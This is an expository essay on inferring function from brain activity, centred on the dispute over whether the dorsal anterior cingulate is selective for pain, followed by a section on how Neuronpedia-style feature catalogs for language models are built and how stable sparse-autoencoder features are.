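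Tasks would probably also produce similar maps if they shared only arousal or effort. Comparing an experimental task with a control task should remove whatever they have in common, but the experimental task is often harder, so a difference in effort can remain. Badke D'Andrea's *Action mode subnetworks for decision making* describes a network that combines arousal with a more specific role. In this "action mode", a person is alert, attends to the outside world, and turns plans into movements. Damage to the network's regions reduces voluntary behavior while sparing other functions, which suggests that they help produce action rather than merely becoming active alongside it. The network also has subnetworks, so it may have both a shared state and specialized parts.

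The best evidence that a region can contain a mix of specialized areas comes from the insula. Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, used brain maps from 540 individual participants in 36 studies, nine in each of four domains: pain, appetitive processes such as reward, aversive processes other than pain, and cognitive control. They calculated Bayes factors for activation and for its absence at each voxel. A voxel counted as selective only if there was evidence that it activated in one domain and evidence, not just a nonsignificant result, that it didn't activate in the other three.

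| Zone within the insula | Voxels (of 6,012) |
|---|---|
| Active in all four domains | 120 |
| Selective for pain | 320 |
| Selective for cognitive control | 142 |
| Selective for aversive processes | 75 |
| Selective for appetitive processes | 14 |

The zone active in all four domains was in the dorsal anterior insula on both sides of the brain. It also ranked in the top 5% of voxels for diversity across Neurosynth's topics, and it responded in all four domains again in separate data from 608 people. The pain-selective zone was farther back, in line with the shift that Yarkoni and colleagues found. Treating the insula as one region would make its parts look less selective than they are. Kwon and colleagues argue that pooling peaks can have the same effect, because smoothing the coordinates can make neighboring areas appear to overlap.

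The results from Kwon and colleagues also count against one simple version of the arousal explanation, in which arousal raises activity uniformly across the insula. Pain did raise activity across the whole insula more than the other domains did. But the researchers removed each person's average level before looking for zones, so a uniform rise couldn't have produced the shared zone. Arousal might still affect that zone in particular.

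Kwon and colleagues warn that even this shared zone might contain several specialized populations, since each voxel probably includes neurons that respond to different things. The maps for different domains also came from different studies. Neighboring areas that are distinct in every individual can overlap in a group average because their exact positions vary from person to person.

Scanning the same people in many tasks avoids that problem. Pinho (2021), in *Subject-specific segregation of functional territories*, contrasts mapping functional areas within individuals with the usual practice of averaging a group's results on a single task. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the Individual Brain Charting project, which scans 12 participants on a wide range of tasks. Results from so few people and one set of experimental designs may not generalize, so the paper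 recommends combining them with databases that cover many independent studies.

Another within-person study, *Multimodal gradients unify local and global cortical organization*, instead measured how much each region's connections changed across nine tasks performed in a high-field scanner. Connections changed most in the medial temporal lobe and orbitofrontal cortex, and less in the medial frontal lobe, which contains the pre-SMA. A frequently active region whose connections stay much the same in every task seems more likely to be doing one general job than several unrelated ones. But most of the tasks involved memory or watching films, so they covered a much narrower range than BrainMap does. Scans at this scale also can't show whether the same neurons respond in each task, which would require recordings from individual cells.

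## The dispute over whether the dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for pain

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, just above the band of fibers that joins the two hemispheres and directly below the supplementary motor area (SMA) and pre-SMA. It is among the most frequently active parts of the brain, so one would expect its activity to be weak evidence of what a person is doing. Researchers have linked it to pain, emotion, executive control, the detection of conflict between possible responses, and salience, meaning how strongly something demands attention. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used Neurosynth to compare several of these accounts and concluded that pain was the best one. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, replied that its data do not support that conclusion.

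The dispute matters for an influential claim about social rejection. In 2003 Lieberman and Eisenberger reported dACC activity in people who were socially excluded. Because pain also activates the region, they inferred that rejection and physical pain share brain mechanisms. This reverse inference would be much stronger if dACC activity usually indicated pain.

### The evidence for pain

Lieberman and Eisenberger used the June 2015 Neurosynth database, which held 10,903 studies. They first ran forward inference on 21 terms related to pain, executive control, conflict and salience. Studies using any of these terms consistently reported at least some activity in the dACC. They then used the association test, which shows whether studies that use a term report activity at a location more often than other studies do. In this test, most of the terms were associated with little or none of the dACC,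 and only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" were associated with most of it.

To measure the difference, they chose eight evenly spaced locations along the midline of the dACC and looked up the z-scores for four terms at each one. They counted scores above 3.1 as significant.

| | Pain | Executive | Conflict | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies using the term | 410 | 531 | 246 | 222 |
| dACC locations with a significant z-score (of 8) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
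| Highest z-score in the dACC | 11.98 | | | |
| Highest z-score anywhere in the brain | | 6.67 | 5.46 | 6.09 |

At each of the seven locations, they compared pain's z-score with those of the other three terms by dividing each difference by √2. Pain's was significantly higher every time. They also ranked every term in the database at all eight locations. "Pain" came first at six and second at another, behind "clinically". At the eighth, where "pain" itself was not significant, the top term was "chronic pain".

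A z-score of 11.98 is about as high as the top Neurosynth scores for some of the least controversial links between a region and a function, such as 13.30 for "visual" in the visual cortex and 10.41 for "memory" in the hippocampus. In a later blog post, Lieberman and Eisenberger argued that people who trust such maps for the visual cortex should not dismiss them for the dACC just because the result is unexpected.

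The number of pain studies cannot fully explain the result either. "Noxious" appears in only 85 studies, yet it covered more of the dACC than "executive", which appears in 531, or "motor", which appears in 1,910. Broad terms such as these produced strong results in other parts of the brain, so the test could detect them.

The evidence is most persuasive against theories that explain pain's effect on the dACC as a by-product of something more general. Some researchers had proposed that pain activates the region only because pain is salient. If so, studies of salience should also report dACC activity unusually often, but the association map for "salience" had no significant voxels there. This test may be weak because the term has several meanings in the literature, which could dilute a real association. Even so, Yarkoni agreed that salience, conflict and cognitive control did not adequately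 explain what the dACC does.

Lieberman and Eisenberger also suggested that the dACC had a reputation for doing everything partly because researchers mistook other regions for it. Studies that use the term "dACC" most consistently report activation in the SMA. Yarkoni replied that this reflects how often the SMA activates in studies of every kind. The same reasoning would imply that neuroscientists confuse the middle cingulate with the anterior insula, because studies that use the term "middle cingulate" most consistently report activation in the anterior insula. The association map for "dACC" does fall in the dACC. But both sides had made the mistake themselves, in Yarkoni's 2011 paper and the 2003 study of exclusion, which each applied the name "dACC" to a location in or near the SMA.

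The upper border of the dACC is uncertain in some people because they have an extra fold, the paracingulate sulcus, that extends the cingulate upward. In one study, 16% of people had a prominent fold on both sides and 44% had one on one side. Counting the one-sided cases as half, Lieberman and Eisenberger estimated a 38% chance (37% after adjusting for the proportion of women) that activity just above the usual border comes from this fold and not from the SMA or pre-SMA. Some of the conflict-related activity that they placed outside the dACC may therefore belong to it.

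### Why z-scores can't establish selectivity

In *Still not selective* and an earlier post, Yarkoni objected mainly that a z-score is evidence only that an association isn't zero, and doesn't measure how probable pain is. A z-score of 12 is compatible with a 25% or a 95% probability of pain.

In parts of the dACC, Neurosynth gives "pain" a posterior of about 85% with its standard even prior. But the word appears in only about 3.5% of the studies. Replacing the even prior with this figure gives:

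likelihood ratio = 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67

prior odds = 0.035 / 0.965 = 0.036

posterior odds = 5.67 × 0.036 = 0.21

posterior = 0.21 / 1.21 = 0.17

So a study picked at random from those in the database that reported activity there would have about a 17% chance of using the word "pain". Even this is high for the region. Using the real frequency as the prior, Yarkoni found that most dACC voxels had a posterior of 10% or less. The highest values in the brain, 15% to 20%, were in the posterior insula.

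Comparing the z-scores of two terms doesn't show which has the larger effect, because a z-score also grows with the number of studies. Yarkoni gives an example in which one term has a proportion of 0.65 based on 1,000 studies and another has 0.80 based on 100. Tested against 0.5, these proportions give z-scores of 9.5 and 5.9. Lieberman and Eisenberger's formula gives (9.5 − 5.9) / √2, or about 2.5, which by the usual standard is a significant difference in favor of the first term. Yet the second term has the larger effect, and a direct test of the two proportions confirms this.

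Lieberman and Eisenberger avoided posteriors because small samples can make them extreme. If a coin lands heads on both of two flips, the estimated probability of heads is 100%, but nobody should rank that coin above one that landed heads on 51% of 10,000 flips. This problem affects Yarkoni's own rankings. At (0, 22, 26), in the dACC, the terms with the highest posteriors were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At (−2, 30, 22), they were "abuse" (85%) and "incentive delay" (84%), which refers to a task in which people wait for a reward. With more than 3,000 terms, some rare ones will rank highly by luck. Yarkoni answered that researchers should withhold judgment about terms with too few studies. That seems right, but then a list of top posteriors is not a reliable guide to selectivity either. A better comparison would estimate each term's effect and show how uncertain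 the estimate is.

Yarkoni tried something closer to this, comparing studies that concerned only one of two topics. Studies of pain reported dACC activity significantly more often than studies of emotion or touch, but not significantly more often than studies of salience, fear or autonomic control (the regulation of functions such as heart rate). Lieberman and Eisenberger objected that leaving out studies of both topics can make the remaining studies unrepresentative, much as people with depression but no anxiety are unusual among people with depression. The test also had little statistical power because it used only a few hundred studies, so it doesn't show that pain and fear activate the dACC equally often.

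The same caution applies to Lieberman and Eisenberger's results for executive control and salience, as Yarkoni pointed out. A z-score below the threshold is not evidence that a process leaves the dACC inactive. Showing that would require a test like the one Kwon and colleagues later used in the insula.

### Counting the studies by hand

In 2016 ten neuroscientists, including Wager, Atlas, Yarkoni and Poldrack, published a joint criticism, *Pain in the ACC?*. They sorted studies themselves instead of using Neurosynth's word-based labels. They chose (0, 10, 34), one of the seven locations that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain. Neurosynth listed 647 studies with activation within 8 mm of it. Wager's laboratory read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and classified each by topic.

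| Topic | Share of the 240 studies |
|---|---|
| Cognition | 50% |
| Social and emotional processes | 20% |
| Pain, touch and other bodily processes | 19% |
| Pain alone (included in the row above) | 12% |

Most of the rest were hard to classify or irrelevant, such as studies of the brain at rest. Pain was about as common as language, emotion, attention or memory. Someone who inferred pain from activity at this location would therefore be wrong about most of the studies that report activity there.

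Lieberman and colleagues argued in their 2016 *Reply to Wager et al* that "hit rate-adjusted effects" and posteriors with "fair priors" are important. The first term presumably refers to adjusting for the number of studies on each topic, and the second presumably means even priors.

Such an adjustment corrects for differences in how often topics are studied. Suppose a database has 400 studies of pain and 1,600 of memory, and a region is active in 60 of the pain studies and 80 of the memory studies. Pain accounts for only 43% of these activations (60 of 140) because there are more memory studies. But the region is active in 15% of pain studies and 5% of memory studies, so pain's adjusted share is 15 / (15 + 5), or 75%. However, the adjusted share depends on how the researcher divides up the topics. If memory were split into two topics, each with a rate of 5%, pain's share would fall to 60%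 even though none of the results had changed.

Most of the large gap between the two sides' numbers disappears when both use the same prior. In the next table, the likelihood ratio compares pain with everything else in the database. The first three rows start from a posterior with an even prior, the fourth from the count of studies, and the last from a posterior with the real frequency as the prior. The remaining figures follow from Bayes' rule and pain's 3.5% share of the database.

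| Reported figure | Likelihood ratio | Posterior with even prior | Posterior with 3.5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarkoni's example in the dACC | 5.7 | 85% | 17% |
| Lieberman and Eisenberger at (0, 26, 26) | 4.0 | 80% | 13% |
| Yarkoni at (0, 22, 26) | 4.6 | 82% | 14% |
| Count by Wager and colleagues | 3.8 | 79% | 12% |
| Yarkoni's upper limit for most dACC voxels | 3.1 | 75% | 10% |

The row for the count is approximate, because Wager's laboratory classified studies by topic, while the 3.5% is based on the use of a word. Still, the figures imply that activity multiplies the odds of pain by at most about 3 in most of the dACC, and by about 4 to 6 at the other locations in the table. That is weak to moderate evidence on the scale that Poldrack applied to Broca's area. The 12% that Wager and colleagues presented as a refutation is nearly as strong evidence for pain as the 80% posterior that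 Lieberman and Eisenberger gave for (0, 26, 26).

The count also gives a rough estimate of how often pain activates this part of the dACC. Neurosynth then held about 11,400 studies, of which about 400 used the word "pain". If 12% of the 647 studies concerned pain, then about 78 of those 400 reported activity near this location. That is only about a fifth of pain studies, compared with about a twentieth of other studies. Finding no activity there is therefore almost no evidence against pain.

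### The choice of prior

Neither prior gives the probability that a particular person is in pain. Yarkoni acknowledges that the 3.5% prior reflects what researchers study, and that pain might be ten times as common in ordinary life. Nobody believes that half of all studies are about pain, as the 50% prior implies.

Using the database's frequencies can also obscure which process a region favors. "Motor" appears in about 18% of studies, and its posterior is higher than that of "pain" throughout the dACC. Yarkoni correctly concludes that "motor" is a better guess than "pain" for the topic of a study in the database that reports dACC activity. But if the posterior for "motor" were 20%, the activity would have raised its probability by only two percentage points. Almost all of its lead over "pain" would come from the number of motor studies in the database, which has nothing to do with the dACC.

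Edouard Machery's proposal to compare likelihoods and leave out priors avoids this problem. Lieberman and Eisenberger's figures for (0, 26, 26) make it possible to try. With an even prior, the posterior was 0.80 for "pain" and 0.61 for "conflict", which correspond to likelihood ratios of 4.0 and 1.6. Each ratio compares a term with all studies that lack it, so a direct comparison needs one more step. If p is the share of studies that use a term and LR is its likelihood ratio, the activation rate in those studies, relative to the location's base rate, is

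LR / [1 + p × (LR − 1)]

This gives 3.6 for pain and 1.5 for conflict. Activity at this location therefore favors pain over conflict by a factor of about 2.3, whatever the priors. This evidence is weak, and also uncertain because the z-score for conflict was only 1.37.

Machery's method suits the question of what a region responds to, because its result doesn't depend on how popular a topic is. Researchers still have to choose which labels to compare. At (0, 22, 26), the posteriors for "pain" and "empathic" were 82% and 81%, so activity there hardly favors one over the other. The two labels probably overlap, because many studies of empathy show participants someone else in pain. Researchers also can't decide what to believe about a new scan from a likelihood comparison alone. If the participants were doing a conflict task and nothing was hurting them, a factor of 2.3 in favor of pain would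 not make pain the better explanation.

Florian Hutzler's approach takes the probabilities from the task at hand. Suppose a researcher applies painful heat and is 90% sure that the participant feels pain. With Yarkoni's likelihood ratio of 5.67, dACC activity raises this probability to 98%. If the task only involves looking at pictures and the prior is 1%, the same activity raises it to 5%. In both cases, the researcher would have reached the same conclusion without the scan. The scan matters most when the prior is in the middle. For example, it raises a prior of 20% to 59%.

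But the likelihoods also depend on the task. A difficult conflict task might activate the dACC in 40% of experiments when participants are comfortable and 60% when they are in pain. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5, and a prior of 20% would rise only to 27%. Hutzler's approach is right for interpreting an individual experiment, including the 2003 study of exclusion, but Neurosynth can't supply the two rates it requires, because that would take many experiments that use the same task with and without pain.

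### The choice of alternatives and the meaning of "selective"

Lieberman and Eisenberger's main comparison left out fear, reward and autonomic control, although other researchers had linked all three to the dACC. In their supplementary maps, "fear", "distress" and "negative affect" each had a smaller cluster in the dACC than pain did, and "reward" had one at the front that overlapped little with pain's. Yarkoni also found associations between the dACC and autonomic control.

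Calzavarini and Cevolani use this dispute to illustrate a standard objection to inference to the best explanation, that the best explanation considered may still be a poor one, the "best of a bad lot". Pain may be a better description of the region than executive control, conflict or salience and still not be a good one.

Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that fear and autonomic responses were not really alternatives to pain. They held that the dACC sounds an alarm when something is distressing, and that pain, fear and bodily arousal are all part of that process. They added that experimenters often use painful shocks to make people afraid, so fear studies may activate the dACC because of the pain. At all seven locations where pain was significant, its z-score was higher than fear's. Yarkoni answered that the argument works equally well in reverse, since pain usually causes fear and changes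 in heart rate. A supporter of the fear theory could exclude pain on the same grounds and claim that the dACC is selective for fear. The data can't settle this, because a label for a whole article doesn't show whether its fear contrast involved a shock. BrainMap codes each contrast separately, so it would be better suited to the question.

Lieberman and Eisenberger speculate at the end of their article that the dACC monitors threats to lasting survival goals, including hunger, thirst, breathlessness and social rejection. If so, pain is one of several things that activate the region, which is hard to reconcile with the article's title.

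Comparisons between topics may also reflect how strongly experimenters can produce each state. A heating device can reliably cause real pain in a scanner, but an unpleasant photograph produces only mild disgust or fear. Yarkoni suspected that this difference inflates pain's associations, because pain studies report more activity than others do across much of the brain. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that researchers can ethically cause only fairly mild pain but can easily produce conflict at full strength. Both points are plausible, and Neurosynth has no measure of intensity to correct for either.

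Much of the exchange concerned what "selective" means. The two sides set out three definitions:

- **Strong selectivity:** pain, and nothing else, activates the dACC.
- **Weak selectivity:** pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other processes of interest do, here executive control, conflict and salience.
- **Realistic selectivity:** the region has a robust association with pain and a negligible one with every other readily available alternative, and the researchers have made sure to include the main functions that others have proposed.

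Lieberman and Eisenberger wrote that they had meant the weak sense of "selective" and would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated". They noted that vision researchers routinely call a patch of cortex selective for faces after testing only a few kinds of picture. Yarkoni, who proposed the realistic definition, did not object to that usage when readers can see what was compared. But promising the "best general psychological account" of a region implies a much wider search, and Neurosynth can rank thousands of terms in seconds.

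The dACC clearly fails the strong test, since even Lieberman and Eisenberger's own forward maps show other processes activating it. It fails the realistic test because it is also associated with fear, reward and autonomic control. It probably passes the weak test when pain is compared with conflict and executive control, although comparing z-scores was a poor way to show this, and Yarkoni's direct comparison of pain with salience found no significant difference. The weak definition is acceptable only if the claim names the alternatives, because otherwise the same region can be selective for pain in one article and for fear in the next. The realistic definition is closer to what most readers would understand by "selective", but it needs a numerical threshold for "negligible", because with thousands of overlapping terms and enough studies, almost any region will have a detectable association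 with several of them.

Yarkoni rejected the suggestion that the two sides mostly agreed, but accepted that parts of the dACC, particularly toward the back, are preferentially activated in studies of painful stimulation. Yarkoni also accepted that those parts probably contribute more to pain than to some of the cognitive processes others have assigned to them. This is a substantial part of what Lieberman and Eisenberger had found, but the data don't support the further claim that pain is the best description of the whole region.

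### Later evidence on the region

In 2016, De la Vega, Chang and colleagues published a broader analysis of Neurosynth, *Large-Scale Meta-Analysis of Human Medial Frontal Cortex Reveals Tripartite Functional Organization*. They grouped the voxels of the medial frontal cortex, which includes the dACC and the SMA, by which other parts of the brain tended to be active in the same studies, rather than by anatomical borders. From 9,721 studies, they identified three zones from back to front, which divided further into nine subregions.

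They then tested 35 psychological topics, including pain, fear, reward, conflict and working memory. For each subregion they compared studies that activated at least 5% of its voxels with studies that activated none, and calculated

log odds ratio = ln [P(topic | active) / P(topic | inactive)]

A positive value means that the topic is more common among studies that activate the subregion. The back zone was mainly associated with movement, and the front zone with reward, social thinking and memory for events. The middle zone was associated with cognitive control, pain and emotion. Every subregion was associated with more than one kind of mental state.

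This study comes much closer to the wide search that the realistic definition requires, and it didn't find a region devoted to pain. However, it isn't independent evidence, because Yarkoni and Wager co-wrote it and it used the same automatically collected peaks and labels as the study they had criticized. Because it grouped voxels into nine subregions, it could also have missed a small pain-selective patch within a larger mixed area.

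An experiment avoids some of these problems by producing several states in the same people. *Distinct Regions within Medial Prefrontal Cortex Process Pain and Cognition* reports one that varied pain, conflict and prediction error (the difference between what a person expects and what happens). Conflict and prediction error activated overlapping areas higher up, and pain activated an area lower down. This supports Lieberman and Eisenberger's view that pain and cognition occupy different places. But when the researchers accounted for who had the extra fold, the effects of prediction error extended across the upper part of the dACC and into the pre-SMA. The experiment also compared pain with only these two alternatives, so it can't show whether the lower area responds differently to pain and fear.

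Recordings from individual neurons suggest that no single label describes the dACC. Wager and colleagues cite studies that found dACC neurons responding to attention, emotion, movement and expected rewards, and report that only a small minority respond to pain. The region has about 550 million neurons, and a peak coordinate can't show which of them were active. Wager and colleagues also cite evidence that physical pain and social rejection produce distinguishable patterns within the dACC. Two experiences can therefore activate the same region without sharing the mechanism that makes one of them painful, which weakens Lieberman and Eisenberger's 2003 inference about rejection.

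## How catalogs of language-model features are built

Anyone with a copy of a language model can record all of its neurons on every token, whereas no instrument can record all 550 million neurons of the dACC at once. A feature catalog condenses recordings of a model into one page per neuron or feature. To build one, researchers choose which units to describe, run the model over a fixed corpus, store a summary of when each unit fires, have a language model write a label for each, and publish the pages. Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, hosts catalogs for dozens of models.

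### From activity to a label

Suppose the unit is a sparse-autoencoder feature. At a given place in the model, each token has a list of numbers, h. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the main list in each layer has 768 numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the autoencoder as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

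Here z is the list of feature activations, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h from them. The function σ sets most activations to zero, and training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ close to h. Each feature has two directions. Its row of W_enc (the encoder) determines when it is active, and its column of W_dec (the decoder) determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

In a common design called TopK, σ keeps only the k largest activations for each token, which fixes the average base rate in advance. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used 16,384 features with k set at 64, so the average base rate was 64 / 16,384, or 0.39%. Doubling the number of features while keeping k the same would halve this average, even with the same model and text.

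The next step is to run the model over the corpus. For a set of GPT-2 small features that OpenAI released in December 2023, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens in total) from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Other releases can use different texts. For each feature, the software calculates the firing density and a histogram of activation strengths, and saves the passages with the strongest activations.

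A language model then writes the label. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 labeled many of the site's features from their top activations. One widely used method, which OpenAI developed for neurons, lists each passage's tokens with the unit's activation next to each, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. For example, "She sold her Toyota in Texas" might become She 0, sold 0, her 0, Toyota 9, in 0, Texas 2. The language model reads several such lists and describes in a phrase what the high-scoring tokens have in common.

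Labeling has to be automated because an autoencoder can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline that writes labels and scores them. In 2024, describing all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cost roughly $21,000, or about 4.6 cents per neuron.

More recent labels can be based on experiments as well as stored passages. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate neurons in one of Alibaba's Qwen models and describe them. A language model could use the descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That corpus was about 3,000 times the size of the one used for the GPT-2 pages, so the "top" examples on those pages are unlikely to be the strongest possible.

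### What a feature page shows

On Neuronpedia, feature 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, from the OpenAI release, has the label "proper nouns, specifically surnames or brand/company names". The page also gives the labeling method (the token-and-activation lists), the labeling model (GPT-4 Turbo), and the corpus. It has no score for the label, so a reader can't tell how well the label predicts when the feature fires.

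Some labels are much vaguer. The label for feature 0 in the same autoencoder begins "words and symbols often linked with specifying details or making lists" and goes on to emphasize proper nouns and acronyms. This would fit something on almost any web page. Both labels mention proper nouns, so they also don't show how the two features differ.

Neuronpedia's pages usually also show an estimate of how a feature affects the model's output. The software multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activity into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. This estimate includes only the feature's direct effect, not anything that later layers do with the feature.

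A page for a feature in a newer model, Google's Gemma 3, shows why this is useful. The feature is labeled "documentation links and related topics", and the tokens it promotes most include "Introduction" (0.66), "Concepts" (0.65) and "Installation" (0.60). But the tokens it suppresses most include "documentation" and "official", along with equivalents in Spanish, French and Chinese. The feature may fire in lists of links, after the word "documentation" has appeared and when a section title is likely to come next. If so, the label describes where the feature fires but not its role in predicting the title.

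The page gives a firing density of 0.006%, or about one token in 17,000. In a corpus the size of the GPT-2 one, the feature would fire on only about 190 tokens. Because the feature fires so rarely, some content could be up to 17,000 times as likely when it fires as it is overall, but a feature that fires rarely can still fire on unrelated things.

Another Neuronpedia panel lists the neurons with the most weight in a feature. For one feature of Pythia-70M, a small research model, the top three neurons together account for only 2.2% of the total weight, so the feature is a mixture of many neurons.

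Users can type in their own text and see whether a feature fires. The launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, calls this testing crucial because the strongest examples can mislead. For the documentation feature, a user could compare a list of links with an ordinary sentence about documentation. Users can also vote on labels, write their own or request one from a newer model, so labels are less permanent than BrainMap's codes. Anyone citing a label should say who or what wrote it.

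### From GPT-2 XL to Gemma Scope 2

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI built the first large catalog by having GPT-4 label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, and described it in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. Most of the labels fit poorly. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable even by the project's most generous measure.

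Later that year, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and published a browser for the resulting features. Human raters scored the model's neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The features scored much higher. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Neuronpedia, which began as a game in which players wrote labels for neurons, added autoencoder features and modeled its pages on Anthropic's.

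Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope then provided sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 and also includes transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so their features describe what the layer computes. Neuronpedia announced Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026.

Neuronpedia now lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions, and holds over five terabytes of data. Its *Introduction* also reports 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in 37 models.

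### Training the autoencoder again

An autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a random seed. If its features were the language model's natural parts, a different seed should lead to the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders that differed only in their seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same text in the same order.

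The features come out in an arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match the features of one autoencoder to those of the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, yet only 42% of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

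Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label predicted well when the feature fired. Its partner in the other autoencoder was an unrelated feature for short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who searched only the second catalog might have concluded that the model had no feature for such citations. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others.

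Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's 42% may come from the smaller autoencoders, the different model and layer, or the looser matching rule, which used only decoder directions.

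The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, also contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, GPT-2 became much worse at predicting the next token without the stable features than without the unstable ones. This was true even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower firing density. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels but only 11% of the labels for stable features.

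The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the space of possible activity. Two mapmakers could likewise describe the same flat field with different axes, one using north and east and the other using northeast and northwest.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They built 100 "true" features in a 32-dimensional space and put 20 of them in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. This shows that features can be unstable for this reason, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

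More training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens of activity from Gemma 2 2B. Only 2% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the reconstructions were already nearly as good, and the labels sometimes scored higher with less data. So a feature may not appear again in another autoencoder even if the reconstruction is good and its label is convincing.

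*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known neuroscience study from 2009, in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "significant" voxels because it didn't correct for the number of tests. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar check by training autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for the autoencoders' features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared across seeds. A catalog could help readers by listing each feature's reappearance rate beside its firing density.

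The choice of seed can also affect comparisons within a catalog. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Some of the similarity between features in neighboring layers may therefore come from the shared seed.

### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid the problem of seeds because they are part of the model itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons also need no extra training. Researchers had abandoned neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts and because autoencoder features promised a sparser description of the model's activity. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that MLP neurons describe that activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

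Cammarata challenged the first. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's function expands during training. One neuron first detected the string "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. A labeler who saw only examples from after training could easily call them unrelated.

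These percentages depend on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. A neuron that fires strongly on the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata counts these as related, but a stricter judge might not.

To test sparsity, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, explaining a single token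 would still involve a very large number of them.

Neuron catalogs also have to handle signs correctly. In most recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(gate) × input

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the gate largely controls whether the neuron has any effect. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a viewer that separates the four combinations of gate sign and input sign, because they can have different functions. A page that lists only the highest activations would miss some of these combinations.

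Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this through its negative activations, the only ones that occur with the gate open. An automatically written description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". The inputs that make it fire seem to combine two unrelated subjects, but its effect on the output is the same for both.

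A catalog of neurons needs a threshold for what counts as firing, because a neuron's value is almost never exactly zero, whereas a TopK feature's value is zero on most tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their values are in the top or bottom 3%. If a catalog applied those cutoffs to each neuron separately, every neuron would have a firing density of 6% by definition, and density would no longer distinguish neurons that respond to common content from those that respond to rare content.

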